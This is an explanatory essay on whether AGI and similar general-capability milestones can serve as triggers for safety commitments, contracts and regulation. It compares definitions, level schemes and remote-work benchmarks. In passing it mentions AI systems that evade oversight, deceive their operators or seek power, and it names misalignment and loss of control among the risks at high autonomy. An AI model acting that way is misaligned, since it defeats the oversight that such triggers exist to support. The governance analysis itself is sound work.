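# General-capability milestones such as AGI as triggers for AI governance

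## What a general-capability trigger is

A general-capability trigger is a rule that obliges someone to act once AI becomes capable enough across a broad range of fields, not just one. The most common milestone in these rules is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Contracts, company policies and proposed laws have all used such milestones.

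The best-known example is a clause in the commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces it to 2019, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Under the terms announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI, and verification would have ended the revenue-sharing between the two companies. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was then worth about $135 billion. Six months later the companies rewrote the deal. Payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the AGI clause was gone.

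### If-then commitments and the six parts of a trigger

In AI safety, triggers usually take the form of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. These commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about timing can sign the same document. Someone who expects the capability next year expects safeguards soon, while someone who expects it never to arrive expects to do little beyond testing. The commitments can also put pressure on companies. Karnofsky's later essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes them as "forcing functions", which work if a company would find it embarrassing to fall short, even when nobody can enforce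 them.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since changed his mind, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and now thinks the strategy of specific commitments was an error and prefers aspirational goals.

Any trigger has six parts, even if its drafters don't state them. Karnofsky's main example, an AI model that acts as an expert adviser to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, illustrates each part.

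The definition describes the ability, in this case giving a college-educated person without relevant expertise enough help to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. The measure is a test that stands in for the ability, since nobody can run the real experiment. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests evaluators could run in practice, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe laboratory task of the same difficulty. The level is how well the model must do on the test, so somebody has to turn "substantial chance" into a number. The verifier decides whether the model has reached that level, and could be the developer, a government institute or an outside panel.

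In this example, the consequence is that the developer may deploy the model only where determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists are highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do this should not even keep the model. The sixth part is a procedure for revision, which matters because the first version of any such rule is a guess, as Karnofsky says of his own.

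### Thresholds on one danger, and milestones on everything

A capability is itself only a proxy for risk, which is what regulators care about. In older industries they often limit risk directly. US aviation rules, for example, cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this approach more principled, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. They would keep training compute, the measure behind the EU AI Act's cut-off, as a first filter, since it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

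Most capability thresholds so far are domain-specific, meaning that each covers one dangerous ability. Karnofsky sketches six: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyberattacks, one on persuasion and one on automating AI research. A general-capability milestone doesn't specify a particular harm, which makes it harder to meet his criteria for a good threshold. According to him, a threshold should have a plausible threat model, which is an account of how the ability would lead to damage. That damage should be very large, for instance a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion. His last criterion is that the threshold's wording should guide the design of a limit eval.

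AGI plausibly meets the damage criterion. It does worse on the other two, because no single test is the hardest test of every ability, and because a system as capable as people would still need some particular ability to cause any given catastrophe. Still, Karnofsky's possible additions to his list include thresholds on general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, which he thinks could produce risks that are hard to predict.

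The two kinds of trigger can also work in sequence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* as a policy template for developers whose models are not yet at the forefront. The template places a "General Capability Threshold" ahead of the thresholds for particular hazards. Used this way, a general milestone identifies the models that deserve a closer look, which is the role Koessler and her colleagues give to computing power.

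### Diffuse risks

Domain-specific thresholds work best for dangers that take a recognisable form. They work less well for diffuse risks, which have no single weapon or event at their source. The usual examples are faster AI research, loss of human control over AI and mass replacement of workers.

AI research is one example. Karnofsky estimates that the leading teams have a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more. AI progress could then speed up dramatically. Models might quickly become far better at designing weapons or breaking into computers. Training methods might change so fast that models become more likely to develop dangerous goals of their own. A lead of a few months might give one company or country a decisive advantage.

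Nearly every part of a trigger is harder to write for a risk like automated research. Karnofsky can cite the trillions of dollars in output lost to COVID-19 as evidence of the harm biological weapons could do, but he calls the gravest outcomes of automated research "speculative and highly debatable". Testing AI on realistic research tasks may take months, and his alternative test, watching whether AI improves much faster than it did in 2022–2024, can detect an acceleration only after it has begun. No single company could provide all the safeguards he lists, which include security against state spies, international coordination and a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power.

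In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Other diffuse risks may never produce a clear point at which to draw a line. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, on jasmi.news, cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many small disruptions, none necessarily alarming by itself, could wear society down until one more causes a collapse.

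Karnofsky avoids the problem by using one ability as a proxy for many. He expects AI to automate AI research before other kinds of research, because developers are training for it and the experiments are quick and need little physical work. A threshold for automating AI research would therefore give warning that other research may soon be automated. Whether this works better than a general milestone depends on whether he is right about the order and whether the risk in question would come from automated research. The replacement of office workers, for example, might not come from it.

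### Three meanings of AGI

A general milestone needs a definition, and the available ones conflict. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill. The definition also leaves open whether physical labour counts, which people the system must outperform, at what price, and whether it must do the work or only be able to. OpenAI now relies on the term less than it did. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give more room to present problems.

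*A Definition of AGI* (2025) does not define AGI in terms of work. It counts an AI as AGI if the AI at least equals a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive skills, and it tests for this with the batteries that psychologists use on people. This definition is more precise about whom the machine must match but less clear about independence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds that this one excludes autonomous agency but does not state whether performing well on request is enough.

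François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles used to test AI models, defines AGI by its ability to learn: "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". This short version of his definition does not specify how efficiently the system must learn or over what range of skills, and it does not mention harm or jobs.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. An AI that does most office jobs unsupervised because its training covered millions of examples of each, but is poor at storing new long-term memories, might well meet OpenAI's definition. It would fail the well-educated-adult test, and Chollet would call its performance memorisation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that the differences between definitions didn't matter in the past. If AI had improved evenly, the way a child does, it would have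 met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it has become far better than people at some tasks and remained far worse at others that look no harder, a pattern known as jaggedness. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" that the best systems are now inside, so serious people claim it has arrived while others put it a decade or more away. She would rather people name the specific change that worries them, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

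### Five tests for a trigger

The first test of a trigger is whether outsiders understand it. When someone announces that a trigger has been met, a minister, a journalist or a rival company should know roughly what has happened. Toner's comparison of AGI to a cloud suggests that AGI may do badly on this test.

A trigger's lead time is the gap between the trigger and the danger it is meant to precede. It is negative if the danger comes first. A trigger has to cover the dangers that matter, including diffuse ones.

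A trigger also has to resist gaming, since a company may want to avoid or hasten declaring it met, depending on whether the declaration would hurt or help the company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that under Anthropic's earlier policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it reached. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI would have released it from obligations.

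The last test is whether meeting the trigger requires a specific action. Anthropic left the upper tiers of its 2023 safeguards largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later, and a trigger with no defined response serves more as a warning than as a rule.

A trigger's coverage and timing both depend on two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous model that does not set off the trigger, and a false alarm is a harmless model that does. Suppose regulators test 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and set the trigger at a score of 70. It catches 8 of the dangerous models and also flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches all 10 dangerous models but flags 27 harmless ones. The change removes 2 misses but adds 18 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

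Real tests produce both misses and false alarms. Karnofsky notes that a model can look weak because the testers prompted it badly, or strong because it memorised similar tasks. He suggests a buffer, which means acting when tests show that the capability is near instead of waiting until it is plainly there. Like the lower bar in the example, a buffer leads to more false alarms. These may be more burdensome for a general milestone, since the safeguards could fall on everything the model does. Even with an accurate score for overall ability, dangerous models can pass as safe if, say, 3 of the 10 are brilliant at cyberattacks and mediocre at everything else.

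### The case for a single milestone

Triggers meant to be less vague than AGI have also proved ambiguous, even for biological risks, which are among the dangers companies have studied longest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) admits that the company found its pre-set levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not confidently say that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Despite careful drafting, the threshold was unclear, and few people outside the field could follow it.

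A general milestone has the advantage that the public can understand it. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably, and anyone who has had a job can picture what a high fraction would mean. A politician can explain this in a sentence, and voters who could not judge a claim about virology can form a view on it and press their government to act.

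The more serious advantage of a general milestone is its breadth. A list of thresholds protects only against the dangers its drafters thought of, and Karnofsky says that his own is not exhaustive and that further analysis may reveal others. A general milestone depends on what the AI can do, not on how it would cause harm, so it can trigger a response to a danger that nobody has described. That response has to use safeguards that don't depend on knowing the danger. Filtering questions about pathogens would be useless against an unforeseen risk, but protecting the weights from theft, admitting outside inspectors and slowing the next training run are worth doing whatever the danger turns out to be.

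A trigger can also help with coordination, because companies and governments that do not trust each other need a point at which they all expect the others to act. Sun calls AGI a Schelling point, a game theory term for an option that people converge on without having arranged it. A small example is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, typically when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Because that condition depends on a forecast, it can be met before AGI arrives, which leaves time to act.

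Anthropic similarly hoped that its own thresholds would prompt other companies and governments to join in. It reports that this mostly did not happen, and blames the thresholds' ambiguity and a political climate hostile to regulation. A better-known milestone would not change the political climate. It might reduce the ambiguity, but only if the parties agreed beforehand on what would count as reaching it.

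Sun compares AGI with 1.5 degrees of warming, which popular accounts treat as a cliff edge. Scientists expect several regional tipping points and cannot say exactly where they lie. Sun thinks the single number encourages people to keep asking whether the world has reached it while the damage builds up unevenly. The comparison can also support using AGI as a trigger. Governments wrote 1.5 degrees into the Paris Agreement of 2015, and campaigners have held them to it since, although no sudden change in nature happens at exactly that point. A partly arbitrary threshold can still help people act together if they agree on how to measure it. They broadly do for temperature, but for AGI they would first have to choose between OpenAI's measure, the psychologists' and Chollet's.

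## Defining the milestone by levels

Rule-makers who cannot settle on one definition of AGI could divide the milestone into levels and attach a consequence to one or more of them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each drawn up such levels. Google DeepMind ranks systems by how well they perform compared with people, while OpenAI ranks them by the kind of activity they can carry out.

### The Levels of AGI

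Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, modeled their scheme on the standard levels of driving automation, which they credit with making policy discussion of self-driving cars clearer. The scheme is a grid whose rows show performance, or how a system compares with people at a given task, and whose columns show generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

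| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
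| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets that level's minimum on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, or "Emerging AGI". They judged it Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most things, including mathematics and getting facts right.

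They also place older definitions of AGI on the grid. Two researchers had claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, which corresponds to Level 1. Morris and colleagues put several definitions at Level 2, including the one used by Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, and they think this level may bring rapid social change. They match OpenAI's Charter definition to Level 4. Two people who both say "AGI" may therefore mean systems three levels apart. A contract that named a level would at least rule out that misunderstanding.

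### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by what it can do, not how it does it. This suits a contract because it leaves out consciousness and human-like understanding, which no court could test for. The second is to count both generality and performance, so a chatbot that can talk about anything but is often wrong does not qualify.

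The third principle requires metacognitive skills, the ones people use to manage their own thinking, such as learning a new task and knowing when to ask for help. It does not require a body or any physical skill. The fourth is to measure potential, not deployment, so a system counts once it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The fifth is to test with realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to score than a multiple-choice exam. The sixth is to describe the path to AGI as well as its endpoint.

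The fourth principle matters most for lead time, because a trigger that measures a model's potential can take effect while the model is still in the laboratory. If the trigger took effect only once the model replaced workers, its timing would also depend on lawyers, regulators and customers, none of whom need to be involved for a stolen model to do damage.

The fifth principle can have the opposite effect. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance. That makes sense for telling customers what to expect, but it is risky for a safety rule because the people a regulator worries about may be the ones who learn to prompt the model well.

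### The separate scale of autonomy

Morris and colleagues add a second scale that describes how people and AI divide the work, because a system's level does not determine how much freedom its users give it.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | AI that would probably make it workable | Risks they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | None | Existing risks |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
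| 2: Consultant | The AI takes a substantial role, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does parts | Expert AGI | Mass displacement of labour, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
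| 5: Agent | The AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment (an AI acting against its developer's intentions), concentration of power |

Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people can choose not to use it. Morris and colleagues point out that people may still want to drive an ordinary car when fully self-driving cars exist, whether for pleasure or to pass a driving test. Because autonomy is a choice, rule-writers can limit it when a model reaches a general milestone, giving the milestone a consequence that such milestones often lack. For instance, a rule could require that once a model reaches Expert AGI, its developer deploy it only as a consultant or collaborator until an outside body approves more autonomy.

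Morris and colleagues expect the risks to differ by performance level. Below Expert, they expect harm to come mainly from what people do with AI. At Expert, they expect job losses across many industries but fewer harms from AI errors. They place most concerns about extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, at the top two levels. These are predictions, and Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level.

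*Levels of AGI* notes that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter, and a single level doesn't capture this. A model that learns a lot of chemical engineering before it learns much ethical reasoning could be dangerous even at a low overall level. The paper proposes including tests of dangerous abilities in any AGI benchmark and linking the results to tiers of safeguards such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Such a benchmark would partly be a list of domain-specific thresholds.

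### What the grid leaves to the rule-writer

Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark. They have not settled which tasks make a system general, what proportion of them it must master, or whether some should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too, and they mention 90 per cent only as an example of a possible rule.

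These choices can decide the result. The scores below, for a typical frontier model of 2026, are invented because good comparisons with people do not exist for the full range of tasks, but the pattern follows what researchers report. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, found that between 2023 and 2026 the leading systems passed expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Mineault and Griffiths (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, list abilities that current benchmarks hardly measure, among them metacognition, lifelong learning and social reasoning, and argue that progress stalls where training data and tests are scarce.

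Suppose the first task list contains ten well-specified tasks of the kind found in offices and exams, such as answering science questions, coding and summarising documents. The model reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on eight tasks, including two at the 99th, and scores at the 85th and 70th on the other two. The second list has one task for each of ten mental abilities. The model reaches the 90th percentile on reasoning, problem solving and producing text. It scores between the 50th and 90th on perception, attention and social understanding. On learning, memory, metacognition and planning, it scores below the 50th but still above an unskilled person.

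| Share of tasks required | Level on the first list | Level on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 10 | Expert | Competent |
| 8 in 10 | Expert | Emerging |
| 9 in 10 | Competent | Emerging |

If the rule requires nine tasks in ten, the model is Competent AGI on the first list and Emerging on the second. Competent is the level closest to most definitions of AGI, so a contract tied to it would take effect under the first list but not the second. If the rule requires eight in ten, the model's ratings differ by two levels. Both lists are reasonable, since the first is closer to the work employers pay for and the second is closer to the range of human mental abilities. A list assembled from existing benchmarks would probably make the model look more capable than it is, if Mineault and Griffiths are right that AI improves most where good tests already exist.

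The comparison group can matter just as much. Suppose that one adult in fifty can program and that a model beats half of those who can. Among programmers it is at the 50th percentile, which is Competent. Among all adults it beats the 98 per cent who cannot program plus half of the remaining 2 per cent, which puts it at the 99th percentile, or Exceptional. Morris and colleagues avoid this by comparing systems only with people who have the skill, but then somebody has to decide who counts as skilled. Someone who finished an evening course in coding and a professional engineer might both count, and a model could be well ahead of the first and behind the second.

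Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people an AI is compared with may use tools, including AI tools. They give the example of a self-driving car, where the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern safety equipment, because that is the driver the car would replace. The same reasoning would raise the standard for AI every year as people's tools improved, so a model could drop a level without changing.

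The unsettled choices could also let companies game the levels. According to Morris and colleagues, showing that a system is not an AGI at a given level only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, a company that wanted to avoid declaring a level could probably always find some, while one that wanted to declare a level early could argue that the failures were too unusual to matter. Morris and colleagues accept that this argument will be correct at some point. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. This would make it harder to train for the test, but parties to a contract would be agreeing to a standard that somebody else can change after they sign.

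*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for treating generality and autonomy explicitly, but notes that the scheme has no set procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Those decisions, and certification, remain linked to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scheme. Google DeepMind also builds some of the models that the levels would grade, so a regulator would need to move these decisions elsewhere.

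Another weakness of the grid is that it has only two columns for breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. Having more levels would help with a system that is excellent across, say, all of software and finance but useless elsewhere. The grid has to call it either narrow or a poor generalist, and a regulator would learn little from either label about a system that could disrupt two large industries. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that, in discussions of general-purpose technology, breadth alone is not enough to transform a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

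### How Google DeepMind has used the levels since

Google DeepMind's safety researchers built their plan for severe risks, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), around one square of the grid. It considers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 2023 scheme called this level "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues renamed it "Exceptional", and Morris and colleagues later adopted the change. The level sets the scope of the plan, which includes AI agents and some forms of AI improving AI but leaves superintelligence to future work.

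Shah and colleagues use Exceptional AGI as an illustration rather than a trigger. They explain that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so "it is not possible to pinpoint a particular capability level" at which the risks will emerge. Google DeepMind, which invented the levels, uses them to plan research. To decide when to add safeguards against misuse, it tests for particular dangerous abilities against domain-specific thresholds under a separate policy, its Frontier Safety Framework. This counts against replacing a list of thresholds with one level. However, Shah and colleagues' plan leaves out most structural risks, which come from many people and systems interacting, and a list of thresholds also covers these risks poorly.

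*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capability will not jump sharply as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. If so, a regulator who tied preparations to Competent AGI should see it arrive before Exceptional AGI. But the paper also treats it as plausible that AI could speed up its own development. The levels would then still arrive in order, but with very little time between them, so choosing a lower level as the trigger would not guarantee a regulator a year's notice.

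In 2026 the laboratory moved away from giving each system one overall level. In January, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Meredith Ringel Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposed profiles that record how uneven a model's capabilities are. In March, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) set out a method for drawing such a profile. The March paper's co-authors included Legg, Morris and others from the 2023 paper.

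They divide human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would first test the AI on many tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that the AI cannot have seen the answers in training. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty.

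This settles some of what the 2023 grid left open. The comparison group is a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed upper secondary school, rather than "skilled adults" or the well-educated adult of *A Definition of AGI*. Such a sample is easier to recruit than skilled adults and sets a lower bar in most specialised fields. The ten faculties replace the undefined set of tasks, and a system has to do well on all of them. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, and that one above the median in all ten is likely to perform well in many real-world settings. "Above the median on all ten" would be a much clearer trigger than "competent at most cognitive tasks".

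It would still be hard to use. Few tests exist for some of the faculties it depends on. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties where they are most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Scores are also quite uncertain, because a system's results may vary widely when it repeats the same task. A model at the 52nd percentile with a margin of error of five points has not clearly passed or failed. Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in a given faculty affects practical work, so it is unclear what a regulator should fear from a system that has just passed the test for the tenth faculty.

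They recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in search, software or other models, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that the same model may look more intelligent inside better software, much as a person might with a calculator, and that a memory test means little if the system can search the internet. This makes it unclear whether a rule's threshold should apply to the model or to the whole system. If an outside programmer can push a released model over the threshold by writing better software around it, the developer's own test at release will not have detected this.

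Burnell and colleagues also leave out what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They think separate tests are needed for how willing it is to take risks and how well it fits human values. Two systems with identical profiles could therefore need very different safeguards against a risk such as loss of control.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its own ladder to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported on it two days later, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages from the document Bloomberg reproduced:

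1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

According to Quartz, OpenAI's second tier means solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. The Edge Singapore describes an agent as able to spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. Fortune (2024) remarked that the tiers might make OpenAI's progress towards AGI look systematic and driven by metrics.

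The reported descriptions contain very little that can be measured. Only the second stage includes a comparison group. The third gives a length of time but no success rate, so an agent that worked for three days and got most things wrong might qualify. The wording of the fourth varies between reports. A good search engine can "aid in invention", but The Edge Singapore's version requires AI that comes up with innovations itself. The fifth does not specify the type of organisation, which could be a corner shop or a hospital.

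Without a test, a claim to have reached a stage is mostly a matter of judgement. According to Quartz, OpenAI's executives believed in July 2024 that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. Jasmine Sun later wrote on jasmi.news that current models had passed the first two levels of both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scales. On Google DeepMind's numbering, passing Level 2 would mean that Competent AGI had arrived. Yet the same essay puts the frontier one level below Competent, so her two statements are consistent only if she counts Level 0 as the first level. A press release could certainly be just as ambiguous.

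### Ranking quality or ranking activity

Google DeepMind's levels set a higher standard for the same kind of ability at each step, while OpenAI's stages introduce different abilities. Moving from chatbot to reasoner requires better thinking, from reasoner to agent requires acting over time, and from innovator to organisation requires coordinating a great deal of work at once. A system need not acquire these abilities in order. AlphaFold has aided scientific discovery but cannot hold a conversation, so it arguably fits the fourth stage (innovator) but not the first (chatbot). A rule that applied "from the third stage upwards" would therefore need to specify whether a system must also have passed the earlier stages.

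The two ladders also differ on when AI becomes an agent. OpenAI puts agents in the middle, before AI that can invent things. Morris and colleagues put full autonomy at the top of their scale and expect it to work well only with Exceptional AGI or beyond, because they assume that such an agent acts as its users intend without constant supervision and knows when to consult them. OpenAI's third stage, as reported, does not require this reliability. A company could therefore have an "agent" in OpenAI's sense years before it had one in Google DeepMind's. A rule about loss of control should cover the period in between, when AI acts for days without being dependable.

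For that risk, activity is probably the better measure, since an AI that acts unsupervised for several days can do harm that a smarter one that only answers questions cannot. For the replacement of workers, quality matters more, because few employers would hire an agent that works all week but does the job badly. A rule could combine the two by requiring, say, that the AI work unsupervised for three days on research tasks and do as well as the median researcher. This requirement would be much easier to test than either ladder, but it would describe a particular job and lose the breadth that made a general milestone attractive.

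## Defining the milestone by a job

Defining a general milestone by a job can make it concrete, if the job is broad enough. The usual candidate is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company could hire into a remote job as it would a person, without redesigning the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the future of AI.

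Aschenbrenner extrapolated the growth in spending, chips and algorithms. He expected models to gain the equivalent of a thousand to a million times more computing power in about four years, enough to take them from the level of a bright school pupil to the level of an expert worker. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which means removing the limits that stop a model from using ability it already has, for example by giving it tools and time to work through a problem. He thought it plausible that by 2027 the resulting AI would go through onboarding, message its colleagues, use the company's software and work alone for weeks to finish a project.

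### Why hiring appeals as a test

Like Nilsson's fraction of jobs, this milestone is easy to picture, and employers have long practice in judging whether someone can do a job. Jaggedness that an average score would hide also shows up in a whole job. A bookkeeper who handles nine duties brilliantly but invents figures in the tenth will probably be fired, even though their average score across the ten would be high.

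Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, offer a reason to treat remote work as a proxy for general ability. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they took up next. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have the general skills to take up new jobs as they appeared. This supports a milestone that covers remote work broadly much more than one that names a single job.

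### What a rule would have to fix

"Can do the job of a remote worker" is too loose for a contract. The drafters have to specify which job, because if any remote job counts, the easiest one sets off the trigger, and if the AI must be able to do every remote job, the trigger may come long after the dangers do. They also have to specify seniority, because junior staff mostly do work that others have defined for them, while senior staff decide what needs doing. Anthropic's threshold specified both the profession and the level by referring to an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher".

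Cost is harder to settle because the right limit depends on the risk. An AI that does a clerk's work at ten times the clerk's salary will replace few clerks, so a rule about unemployment should probably count only AI that costs no more than the going wage. A rule about dangerous capabilities should not have this limit, since a government or a laboratory in a race might pay far more.

The definition has to limit how much supervision the AI gets, but it should allow some, since new human recruits also need help. The drafters could set the limit at the amount of a manager's time that a person at the same grade would take. They also have to choose how long the AI must do the job, because some failures, such as forgetting what a colleague explained in the first month, appear only in the third.

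Finally, the rule has to specify whether it covers a set of tasks or the whole role, which includes noticing unassigned work. A fuller clause might say that an AI meets the milestone when, over six months, it does all the work of a mid-grade insurance claims handler, at no greater cost and with no more supervision than a human in that job, and the employer would choose to keep it. A court could apply that clause, but stronger models would be on sale before the six months were up, which is also the problem with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

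### Two tests of remote work

Researchers have built quicker substitutes. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index mostly from projects that freelancers had already completed. They recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent receives the brief and files and has to produce the finished work itself. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

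In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, earning $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36 per cent. Some failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The best score has since risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, dates the result to July 2026 and gives 16.1 per cent, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The two figures differ by less than one project. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best score is probably higher now.

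Part of the rise comes from a better set-up. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. More time and software cannot explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4 per cent. Still, a trigger tied to this score would need to specify the set-up and a budget as well as a score. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while the median project had cost $200 to commission from a person.

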